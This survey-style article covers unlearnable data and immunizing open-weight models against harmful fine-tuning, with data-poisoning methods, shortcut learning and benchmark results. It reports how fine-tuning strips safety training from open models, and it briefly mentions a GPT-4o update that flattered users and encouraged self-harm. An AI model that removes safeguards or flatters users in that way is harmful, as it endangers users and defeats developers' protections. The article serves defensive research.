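# Making models unlearnable for hazardous tasks: lessons from research on unlearnable data

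## What does it mean for data or a model to be unlearnable?

Unlearnable data is training data that someone has altered, usually by changes too small to see, so that a machine-learning model trained on it performs badly on unaltered data. The general name for tampering with training data for this purpose is availability poisoning. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed unlearnable data as a privacy tool, because companies were collecting personal photographs from the web and training commercial models on them without permission. A person who alters a selfie before posting it still has a usable picture, but a model trained on that picture should gain nothing from it.

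Researchers have since looked for the same property in models. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) compared altering the data with altering the model for image generators. Artists can alter their pictures so that a generator fails to learn their style, but then every artist has to do the work. If the publisher alters the generator's parameters before release, the publisher does the work instead. Such a change is a weight-level defence, and it counts as immunization when it blocks a chosen harmful task and leaves the model useful and trainable for other tasks.

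Each case involves a protector, who alters the data or the weights before release, and an outside trainer, who trains on the data or further trains the model afterwards. Most papers use other terms, and they use them inconsistently. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) follows the custom of the poisoning literature and calls the person protecting their photographs the "attacker" and the face-recognition company the "defender", while noting that the company is the one that wants to breach someone's privacy. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) calls the two parties the "poisoner" and the "victim". In papers on weights, the defender publishes the model and the attacker trains it further. Some data papers, including that of Huang and colleagues, also call the protector the defender, so readers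 can't reliably infer who the "attacker" is from whether a paper is about data or weights.

### Training, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, also called weights. Training is the search for good values of them. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples, and the training algorithm changes the weights to bring the loss down. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased, and moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

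θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the current weights, L for the loss, ∇L(θ) for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a positive number that scales the step. Training takes many steps if the learning rate is very small, but if it is too large, a step can overshoot and increase the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

This rule doesn't account for the data the model will be used on later. A trained model is useful only if the patterns that lowered its loss in training also hold for new inputs, and someone protecting data tries to keep those patterns from holding.

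Developers train large models in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a huge, general dataset, which for language models contains trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset to add a skill or change the model's behaviour, and it costs far less.

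Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets fine-tuning use even fewer resources, equally so for harmful and harmless tasks. It takes an existing n × d weight matrix W and adds the product AB of two thin matrices, where A is n × r, B is r × d, and r is much smaller than n or d. Training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

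### A definition for data

Suppose a protector holds a set of labelled images. To each image x the protector adds a perturbation δ and keeps the label. A common limit on δ is 8/255 of the pixel range, which people can hardly notice. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works, state formally what the altered set D′ should achieve. Let Γ be the learning algorithm that the outside trainer runs, and θ = Γ(D′) the weights that come out. With accuracy as the measure of usefulness, the requirement is

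Pr[accuracy of the model θ on clean test data ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − α

The probability accounts for randomness in training, such as the starting weights. The protector wants both τ, the accuracy threshold, and α, the chance that a training run exceeds it, to be small for every algorithm Γ.

The word "every" makes the definition hard to test. Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise, which drives the training loss towards zero so that little remains to learn, to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18 network reached 94.77% accuracy on clean test images after training on the original set and 19.93% after training on the altered one, where guessing would give 10%. Three other networks trained on the altered set scored between 18.89% and 29.00%. These drops are large, but they come from four architectures, and the definition also covers training methods that nobody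 had tried or invented. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that protectors can usually measure τ only on a finite set of models and algorithms.

In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) define learnability by the worst case. Their "True Learnability" is the highest clean accuracy that any model in a given parameter space can reach when an arbitrary learning algorithm may select the parameters from the altered data. This is the right measure for a protector because the protection fails if even one trainer succeeds. It is intractable to compute when the space is unknown, so they instead compute a bound that covers only a restricted region of the space.

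Taken literally, "any algorithm" also includes one that ignores the altered data and returns good weights obtained elsewhere, and no noise can defend against that. The definition is therefore meaningful only if the trainer's knowledge of the task comes from the protected data. Even a modest amount of outside knowledge can greatly increase accuracy. When Wang and colleagues took a network trained on error-minimising noise and fine-tuned it on 5–10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, its accuracy rose from about 0.1 to nearly 0.8.

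A trainer without clean data may not notice that anything is wrong. Trainers usually check a model by testing it on a held-back part of the dataset. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) points out that this part contains the same kind of noise, so the model scores well on it and the trainer may conclude that the model works.

### Why protect the weights of open models?

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before releasing a model, developers normally train it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. With a closed model, they can also add filters and monitor how customers use it. A user who runs an open model on their own machine can switch the filters off, so the only protection left is in the weights, which the user can change by fine-tuning.

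Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a released model to remove its safeguards or add a harmful capability. Casper and colleagues report that just dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone both state-of-the-art safety training and "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a capability from a finished model. Outside laboratories, thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are already in circulation, and modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

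A developer also cannot take back the release of an open-weight model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

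One answer is to keep capable models closed, but that gives up the benefits of open weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), open weights let users adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking and run it locally so that sensitive data stays in-house, and they let outsiders look for the model's flaws. Much of this depends on fine-tuning, so a defence that stopped all fine-tuning would remove much of the reason for publishing the weights.

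### A definition for weights

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, turn these wishes into conditions. The protector chooses a measure of harmfulness and a threshold φ that the model should not cross. The immunized model then has to meet three demands:

- **Stability.** Before any fine-tuning, it performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original model.
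- **Resistance.** Fine-tuning on harmful data does not push its harmfulness above φ. Resistance is strong if this holds however long the training lasts, and weak if the trainer can cross the threshold but needs more steps than their budget allows.
- **Trainability.** On a harmless dataset it improves about as much as the original model would, in about as many steps.

Resistance also has to generalise, because the outside trainer will use a different sample of harmful data from the protector's. Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But they warn that without it, people who only want to do harmless training would have a reason to break the defence.

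*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for when harmful fine-tuning counts as failing, in the simple case where the trainer fits a linear classifier on top of fixed linear features. Learning the harmful task from the immunized features must be much harder than learning it from the raw inputs, so using the released model must be worse than using no model at all. Other tasks must be no harder to learn than from the raw inputs, and the model must still perform well on its original task. The paper measures difficulty by the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, because a large ratio can slow gradient descent.

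The same analysis shows that if the harmful data and the ordinary data vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, no choice of features can make learning slow for one and fast for the other. People who protect data face a milder version of this conflict, because their pictures must still look normal to viewers but don't have to remain useful for training.

Recent measurements show how close a language model can come to meeting all three demands. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) immunized Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmful data alone. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flags. The score was 1.00% after 5 epochs, 3.43% after 10, 27.47% after 20 and 52.50% after 100. Two earlier defences scored only two or three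 points higher after 100 epochs. In another test, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased the score from 1.00% to 34.33%.

Immunization made the model moderately worse for legitimate users, though the effect varied by task. Accuracy fell only slightly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (45.66% to 45.14%), but fell more on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions (76.30% to 71.74%). After harmless fine-tuning, the immunized model did better than the original at sorting news articles (88.47% against 84.10%) and worse at school mathematics (15.97% against 18.17%). The method preserved most of the model's usefulness but provided only weak resistance, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as slowing harmful fine-tuning, not preventing it.

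### Who controls what

In both settings, the protector fixes one part of training, either the data or the initial model, and cannot change it later. The outside trainer then chooses everything else.

| | Protected data | Protected weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the protector fixes | The altered examples | The released weights |
| Training data | The altered examples, plus anything else the trainer holds | Any data, including harmful examples the protector never saw |
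| Architecture | Any | The released one, which the trainer can modify |
| Starting weights | Any, random or pretrained | The released weights, which the trainer can edit first |
| Training algorithm | Any | Any |
| The trainer's alternatives | Clean data from elsewhere | Another open model, or training from scratch |
| What counts as success for the protector | Low accuracy on clean data | Harmful fine-tuning fails; ordinary use and harmless fine-tuning still work |

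The alternatives listed in the table limit how useful either kind of protection can be. For example, a company that scraped the web before people began altering their photographs still has the unaltered ones. Fowl and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of clean and protected images did just as well as models trained on the clean images alone. The noise keeps the protected images from being useful, but it does not make the clean ones less useful.

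Training a model from scratch instead of fine-tuning protected weights is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Rosati and colleagues exclude trainers with that much money from their threat model. Switching to another open model costs almost nothing if a comparable one exists without the defence. Making harmful fine-tuning more expensive therefore helps a protector only until it costs as much as the trainer's next-best option. Present defences may fall far short of even that, since Casper and colleagues observe that thousands of steps of fine-tuning can take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

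## How is protective noise for training data computed?

A protector has to choose the noise before the outside trainer starts work. The best noise would leave the trainer with the worst model, so finding it is an optimisation problem that contains a whole training run. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers solve easier ones instead. Some look for noise that lowers the training loss and others for noise that raises it, yet both approaches can produce data that networks fail to learn from.

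### The full problem

Call the training images x₁ to xₙ, their labels y₁ to yₙ, and the noise on the i-th image δᵢ. L(θ; x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with label y. In the version that Fowl and colleagues give, the protector has to

maximise over δ: E[L(θ\*(δ); x, y)]

where θ\*(δ) minimises over θ: Σᵢ L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

and no entry of any δᵢ may exceed a budget ε in size, such as 8/255.

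The second line is ordinary training on the noisy images, which produces the weights θ\*(δ). The first line measures how badly those weights do on clean images. E is an average over all clean images of the same kind, which the protector can estimate from a held-out clean set. This is a bilevel problem, in which the protector chooses the noise at the outer level and the trainer chooses the weights at the inner level. Recent work still starts from this formulation, including *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025). People who protect weights face a problem with the same structure, with the released weights in place of the noise.

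Choosing protective noise can be treated as a Stackelberg game, in which the protector moves first by adding noise and the trainer responds by training a model. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) proves that a best choice of noise exists in this game, provided that the loss is continuous and the weights stay within fixed limits. The trainer may respond with any weights whose training loss is within a small margin of the minimum, and the protector assumes that the trainer ends up with whichever of these does best on clean data. The margin makes the result more realistic, because real training stops near a minimum and rarely at one. But the proof doesn't provide a way to find this noise. It also covers only one architecture and training loss, while the definition of unlearnable data covers every learning algorithm.

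### Why one step costs a whole training run

The obvious way to search for noise is the way networks search for weights: compute a gradient and take a small step. The difficulty is that the noise does not appear in the clean loss at all. It affects that loss only by changing the weights that training produces. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, show where the trouble lies by applying the chain rule:

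∂L_clean/∂δ = (∂L_clean/∂θ\*) · (∂θ\*/∂δ)

The first factor is easy to compute. The second is how much each trained weight would change if one pixel of one training image changed.

For a few simple models, such as logistic regression, there is a formula for the second factor. Their training loss is convex, which means that every minimum is as low as any other. At the minimum the training gradient is zero, and it must still be zero after a tiny change in the noise, which gives

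∂θ\*/∂δ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L_train/∂θ∂δ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. The loss of a deep network also has many separate minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) reviews earlier studies which found that noise computed on a convex model does not work against a deep one.

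The other exact approach is unrolling, which treats the training run as one long calculation and differentiates through all of it. A single training step is

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L_train(θ₀, δ)

A change in δ alters the training gradient, which changes θ₁ and therefore the clean loss. Even this one step requires the derivative of a gradient. For k steps, the protector has to store or reconstruct k successive versions of the weights and work backwards through them.

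Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 60 epochs, which is about 23,000 steps with 50,000 images in batches of 128. Each update of the noise would require a full run of this length. At 250 updates, the number Fowl and colleagues used for a much simpler problem, the protector would need nearly 6 million training steps, plus the computation to go backwards through them.

Unrolling only a few training steps is computationally feasible, but the protector then tunes the noise against a network that has barely begun training. Fowl and colleagues report that an earlier method of this kind was ineffective against deep networks.

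### What the easier problems leave out

Error-maximising methods often start from a max-min problem, which Zhang and colleagues write as

maximise over δ, minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The protector now maximises the same quantity that the trainer minimises, the loss on the noisy images, and the clean images no longer appear in the objective. This removes the difficult factor from the chain rule. At the trainer's minimum, a small shift in the weights leaves the training loss unchanged, so the protector can treat the weights as constant while computing the gradient for δ. Lu and colleagues warn that the training loss does not necessarily reflect the effect on test data, though they think this reduction may be the only workable one for unlearnable data. Another weakness is that a large network can fit almost any set of labelled images, so the inner minimum is close to zero whatever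 the noise is, and a protector who followed the formula literally would have little to maximise.

Fowl and colleagues avoid this by not letting the weights respond. They train one network on clean data, freeze its weights θ_c, and solve

maximise over δ: Σᵢ L(θ_c; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

This is the standard method for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a trained network misclassifies them. The optimization problem now has one level and leaves out both the loss on clean data and the outside trainer's entire training run. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect that a new network will learn badly from the altered data.

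Huang and colleagues reverse the sign and solve a min-min problem:

minimise over θ and over δ: Σᵢ L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Without the clean loss, the protector and the trainer have the same goal. A good network that fits the images without noise already comes close to solving this problem, so any protection must come from how the algorithm searches for a solution. In particular, the algorithm must reduce the loss mostly by changing the noise rather than the weights.

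A few methods stay closer to the full problem. DeepConfuse, which Feng, Cai and Zhou published in 2019, trains a second network to generate the noise. It alternates between training the surrogate model on noisy images and adjusting the generator to raise the surrogate's loss on clean ones. Gradient alignment looks for noisy images whose training gradient points in the direction that would make a clean-trained network worse. Liu and colleagues tried to solve their game directly, but the usual cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a protector who maximises it can keep raising it without converging, and the gradients explode. They replaced it with a loss that has one, which rewards the protector when the network gives high probability to all the wrong labels.

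### The algorithm of Huang and colleagues

The min-min method uses a ResNet-18 as its surrogate. For CIFAR-10, with separate noise for every image, it works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate for 10 batches on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate's weights still and go through the entire training set. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by 0.8/255 in the direction that lowers the loss. Do this 20 times.
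3. After each move, cut the noise back to the budget of 8/255. A colour value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can therefore end up anywhere between 112 and 128.
4. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the noisy training set. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to the first step.

Steps 2 and 3 are projected gradient descent (PGD). In symbols, with α for the step size,

x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ; x′, y)))

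With a plus sign in place of the minus, the same rule produces adversarial examples.

The algorithm spends far more computation on the noise than on the surrogate's weights. With batches of 128 images, each round trains the surrogate on 1,280 images but updates the noise 20 times for each of 50,000 images, or a million updates in all. Huang and colleagues put the total computation at roughly 60% of a normal training run, which allows only a few rounds. The surrogate has therefore trained on few images by the time its error falls below 1%, so most of that drop must come from the noise.

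They also tested class-wise noise, in which all the images of a class share one pattern. The algorithm builds the pattern in small steps, one for each image of the class in turn, and stops at an error rate of 10%. Class-wise noise needed only a fifth of the training images and about 10% of a normal run's computing time. A protector can add the finished pattern to new images without further computation. However, a pattern repeated across thousands of images is easier to discover.

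On CIFAR-10, class-wise noise reduced the clean accuracy of four architectures to between 13.45% and 16.93%, somewhat lower than noise computed per image. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A ResNet-18 scored 14.81% with per-image noise and 3.95% with class-wise noise, compared with about 71% when trained on clean data. A protector can also compute the noise from a different dataset. Huang and colleagues computed class-wise patterns on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and matched its classes to those of CIFAR-10 by appearance, so that horses received the pattern for zebras. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to around 10%.

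As in the mixing tests of Fowl and colleagues, adding protected images to clean ones helped little, with 40,000 protected CIFAR-10 images raising accuracy only from 84.30% to 86.85%. But when every bird image in the training set had noise and no other images did, the network failed on birds and classified the other nine classes normally.

A person who controls only their own photographs needs to hide a single class. Huang and colleagues tested a similar case in face recognition by protecting the pictures of 50 of the 10,575 people in the WebFace dataset. They computed the noise with the help of 100 other people's faces from a different dataset, since a private user would not have a company's training data. The trained network recognised clean photographs of the 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

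Face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, was harder to prevent. The system compares the internal features that a network computes for each picture, so it needs no earlier knowledge of the person. The network still verified the 50 protected people well because it had learned to compare faces from the 10,525 others. Verification fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, only when the noise covered the entire dataset. Individuals can thus keep a network from connecting their face to their name, but they can't stop it from learning to compare faces.

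### What "nothing to learn" means

Huang and colleagues explain their noise by saying that it tricks the network into finding "nothing" to learn from an image. A small classifier shows what this means. Suppose it computes a score z = w·x from the input x and gives the right label the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its logistic loss is −ln p, and the gradient with respect to the weights is

∇L = −(1 − p)x

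The size of a training step is therefore proportional to 1 − p. If noise raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the image changes the weights one-fiftieth as much.

Invisible changes can have this effect because there are so many of them. To raise p from 0.5 to 0.99, the noise must raise z from 0 to about 4.6. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If the noise moves each number by 8/255 in whichever direction raises z, then z rises by about 96 times the average size of a weight, so an average size of 0.05 is enough.

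The noise makes the loss small for the surrogate, but the outside trainer starts with a different network. With random weights, that network gives the right CIFAR-10 label a probability of about 0.1, so its first gradients are large and it does learn something. If the protection works, it first learns to predict the label from the noise. The probability it gives the right label then approaches 1, and the gradients shrink before it has learned much about the pictures themselves. Huang and colleagues describe their goal in similar terms, as a strong correlation between noise and labels. Later work tested this explanation more cleanly, using patterns that people made without gradients.

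### Noise that raises the loss

Work on error-maximising noise began earlier. In *TensorClog*, Shen, Zhu and Ma (2019) looked for noise that makes the gradients vanish while the loss is still high, so that training gets stuck. Huang's noise also leads to small gradients, but because the loss is already low. On CIFAR-10, TensorClog raised the final training loss by 300% and the test error by 272%, and the altered pictures scored 0.9905 on a similarity index where 1 means identical. However, the test error was low to begin with, and when Fowl and colleagues tried the method on a ResNet-18, the network still reached 84.24% accuracy.

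Yuan and Wu went back to the full problem and replaced the network instead. Their neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA) relies on a result about extremely wide networks. As the width grows towards infinity, training by gradient descent comes to depend only on a fixed function k(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are from the viewpoint of that type of network. The average prediction after training for a time t then has a closed formula:

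predictions on clean images = K_mn K_nn⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηK_nn t)) Y

K_nn holds the similarities among the noisy training images, K_mn holds those between the clean test images and the noisy training images, I is the identity matrix, and Y contains the training labels. The noise enters the formula through K_nn and K_mn. The protector can differentiate the formula directly, without unrolling a training run, and the objective is still the loss on clean images. Although Zhang and colleagues classify NTGA as error-maximising noise, it is closer to the full problem than the max-min formula is. However, it does not model the real network, which has a finite width and a kernel that changes during training.

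The noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.92% to 33.29%. Yuan and Wu needed 5 hours to compute it, compared with 5 to 7 days for DeepConfuse. The result depended heavily on t, the length of training assumed when computing the noise. Noise computed for endless training left the ResNet-18 at 81.45%, probably because real trainers stop long before it would take effect.

K_nn has a row and a column for every training image, so Yuan and Wu split the dataset into blocks and solved each one separately. In one set of tests, accuracy was 89.78% with one image per block, 80.34% with 100, 49.61% with 1,000 and 39.68% with 4,000, so with this method, noise computed for each image alone gave almost no protection. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the amount of computation required as one of the field's main obstacles for large datasets.

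Fowl and colleagues obtained much lower accuracy with the simplest formula. They ran 250 steps of PGD against a frozen ResNet-18 trained on clean data, applying random image transformations during the process. A new ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed data scored 6.25%, worse than guessing. In Huang and colleagues' face-recognition test, accuracy for the protected people fell to 8%, half the earlier figure.

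This was surprising because Huang and colleagues had found that the same kind of noise did nothing when computed per image. They had used only 20 steps, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the disagreement remains. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, retested several kinds of noise on CIFAR-10. The table compares their results for a ResNet-50 that started from pretrained weights with those of Fowl and colleagues for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

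| Noise on the training images | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 from random weights | Clean accuracy, pretrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56% | not given |
| Random | 90.52% | not given |
| TensorClog | 84.24% | not given |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% | not given |
| NTGA | not given | 55.32% |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10% | 40.21% |
| Error-minimising | 19.85% | 30.76% |
| Adversarial examples against a frozen network | 6.25% | 76.56% |

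The method with the best result in one column has the worst in the other. A pretrained network already has useful features before it meets the noise, which could weaken any protection, but the other methods lost only about ten points. Hapuarachchi and Xiong caution that such rankings depend heavily on the dataset and the architecture. They also point to two earlier comparisons that disagreed about whether error-maximising noise beats NTGA. A single accuracy figure for a protection is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a trainer with a different setup, even before that trainer takes any countermeasures. (Researchers have also built noise specifically to survive one of these, adversarial training.)

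### Why opposite recipes can both work

The term "error-maximising" refers to the loss of the protector's surrogate model, not the loss of the outside trainer's model. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, a new ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images classified 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals.

Fowl and colleagues explain this by what the noise contains. Suppose the protector alters a picture of a dog until the frozen network classifies it as a cat. The noise adds features that networks use to recognise cats, too faint for people to notice. The picture keeps its label, "dog", so a new network learns to associate these features with dogs. When it is later given an ordinary picture of a cat, it detects the same features and classifies the picture as "dog". The researchers checked this by altering the images in each class towards one chosen other class, and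 the new networks mixed up exactly those pairs.

They also relabeled every noisy picture with the class the frozen network had assigned to it, so the altered dog was now labeled a cat. Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, which shows that the noise had carried information about the classes but was attached to the wrong labels. An outside trainer cannot use this method because it requires the frozen network, which has to be trained on the clean data.

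The account also helps to explain a result on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A ResNet-18 reached 66.56% accuracy when trained on clean data and 36.63% when trained on data with noise that raised the loss. Noise that pushed each class towards a fixed other class reduced accuracy to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the loss-raising noise pushed most pictures towards the same few classes. Features that appear under hundreds of labels do not help to predict any of those labels, so a network can ignore such features.

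Error-minimising noise adds features that the surrogate links to the correct label. A new network can learn to rely on them too, but clean images don't contain them. In both cases the noise predicts the label throughout the training set, so the training loss falls to almost nothing, but what the network has learned fails on clean images. A network that relies on features missing from clean images should do little better than chance, while one that has learned to link familiar features to the wrong label should be wrong most of the time. The scores of 19.85% and 6.25%, on either side of the 10% that guessing would give, fit that explanation.

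## Why do networks fail to learn from data with such noise?

If protective noise works because it predicts the label, a protector might be able to invent a faint pattern for each class instead of solving an optimisation problem. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2021) tested this idea. It proposed that the noise acts as a shortcut, an easy pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is absent or useless in ordinary data. Shortcuts also arise by accident. For example, cows usually stand on grass in photographs, and some networks fail to recognise cows that aren't on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) reviewed such failures in computer vision, language processing and other fields.

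### Noise that a linear model can classify

Yu and colleagues computed noise with four existing methods and gave each noise pattern the label of its image. They then fitted a linear model, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values, to the noise alone. Such a model is too simple to fit clean CIFAR-10 images well, and its training accuracy on them was only 49.9%. On the noise, its training accuracy was 100% for DeepConfuse, NTGA, error-minimising noise and adversarial examples aimed at a chosen wrong class, and 91.5% for adversarial examples that merely raise the loss. The noise was therefore almost linearly separable by class, although the four methods solve different problems.

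This left open whether separable noise is enough alone, so Yu and colleagues made some without gradients. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around it, one for each image. They stretched each coordinate of a point into a block of 8 × 8 pixels and scaled the result down until it was faint. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 13.54% accuracy on clean test images, between the scores for adversarial examples and error-minimising noise. Generating the synthetic noise took less than three seconds on one processor core, while error-minimising noise took about an hour on a GPU. In Huang and colleagues' face-recognition test, accuracy for the 50 protected people fell to 13.6%, slightly below the earlier 16%, and the protector no longer needed anyone else's photographs.

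One test by Yu and colleagues suggests that linear separability is not sufficient for protection, although they concluded that it is. When they made noise from the same separable points but left out the 8 × 8 blocks, networks still reached high accuracy. The trainer randomly cropped and flipped the images, as is standard, and the noise without blocks did not survive this. A shortcut therefore has to remain easy to learn after the trainer's usual processing.

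### A worked example

A small classifier shows how a model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still be useless. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The input contains a genuine feature equal to y, a shortcut s that also equals y in the training data, and 100 uninformative inputs z₁ to z₁₀₀, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that training produces these weights:

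score = 5s + 0.05y + 0.1(z₁ + … + z₁₀₀)

The classifier predicts the sign of the score. The uninformative part of the score has variance 100 × 0.1² = 1, so its standard deviation is 1. In training, the shortcut and the genuine feature together push the score 5.05 standard deviations towards the correct side, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

On clean data, s is 0, so only the genuine feature's 0.05 is left to outweigh the random part. The accuracy is Φ(0.05), or about 52%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a weight of 2 on the genuine feature, the accuracy would be Φ(2), or about 98%.

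Further training does little to correct the small weight on the genuine feature, because the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as the predicted probability of the right label nears 1. At a score of 5 in favor of the right label, that weight grows roughly 75 times more slowly than at a score of 0. The genuine feature is still in the input, though, and someone who could adjust the weights using clean data would recover the accuracy.

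### More noise without a surrogate model

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, gave each class a rule for continuing a pattern. They fill the first two rows and columns of the noise with random values and then slide a 3 × 3 window across it. In each window, the ninth value is a weighted sum of the other eight:

x₉ = β₁x₈ + β₂x₇ + … + β₈x₁

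The coefficients β depend on the class and the colour channel. Because the starting values are random, each image gets different noise, but all the noise in a class follows the same rules. A filter with the same coefficients and −1 in the ninth position outputs zero wherever the rule holds. The researchers used such filters to set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly. The same ten sets of rules protected three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 93.62% to 11.75%, and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it fell from 96.40% to 6.77%.

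*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a shortcut can be as small as one pixel per image, with the same position and colour throughout a class. For each CIFAR-10 class, the method tries all 1,024 positions with eight extreme colours and chooses the combination that changes the images by a large and consistent amount. The search takes about 30 seconds, and training on the altered images reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.01% to 15.56%. A network trained on clean images still classified 99.52% of the altered ones correctly, so a good solution existed, but training did not reach it. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the weights had moved much less from their starting values than they do on clean data. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that gradient descent settles on the shortcut because it is closer to the starting weights.

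A more direct test of what the networks had learned was to move the noise from each image to another and measure how often a network predicted the label of the image the noise came from. A network trained on clean images did so about 10% of the time, which is chance. A network trained on one-pixel shortcuts did so 72.43% of the time, and one trained on error-minimising noise 48.97% of the time. The result for error-minimising noise is lower than the simplest version of the shortcut account would suggest. This noise is computed for a particular image, which may be why it predicts the label less well on a different one.

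Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, blurred each image slightly instead of adding noise, using a different random 3 × 3 filter for each class. A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred images reached 18.48% accuracy on clean ones. With a single filter for all the classes, accuracy was 90.47%, so the loss of detail was not the main cause of the drop. They also tested the first network on blurred images. Its accuracy was 99.91% when each image was blurred with the filter of its own class, and 2.53% when the filter came from another class. The network was classifying the filters and making almost no use of what the pictures showed. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, later made such data much more useful for training by sharpening the images and filtering their frequencies.

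### What the networks still learn

A network that scores 10% on clean images may still have learned useful features but given them the wrong weights, as in the worked example. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested this by training a ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images and saving it after every epoch. They then replaced each saved network's last layer, which turns features into class scores, and trained only the new layer on 5,000 clean images. For comparison, they did the same with an untrained network, whose random features gave 35.97% accuracy.

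The middle column below gives the best result across all epochs. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the shortcut was removed from the images before training.

| Noise on the training images | Ordinary training | New last layer | Shortcut projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | not given | 90.16% |
| Error-minimising, per image | 24.56% | 39.56% | 65.17% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% | 89.98% |
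| Adversarial examples | 7.96% | 69.99% | 14.74% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 57.12% | 82.21% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 58.73% | 13.03% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 25.75% | 43.31% | 87.99% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35% | 47.70% | 87.94% |

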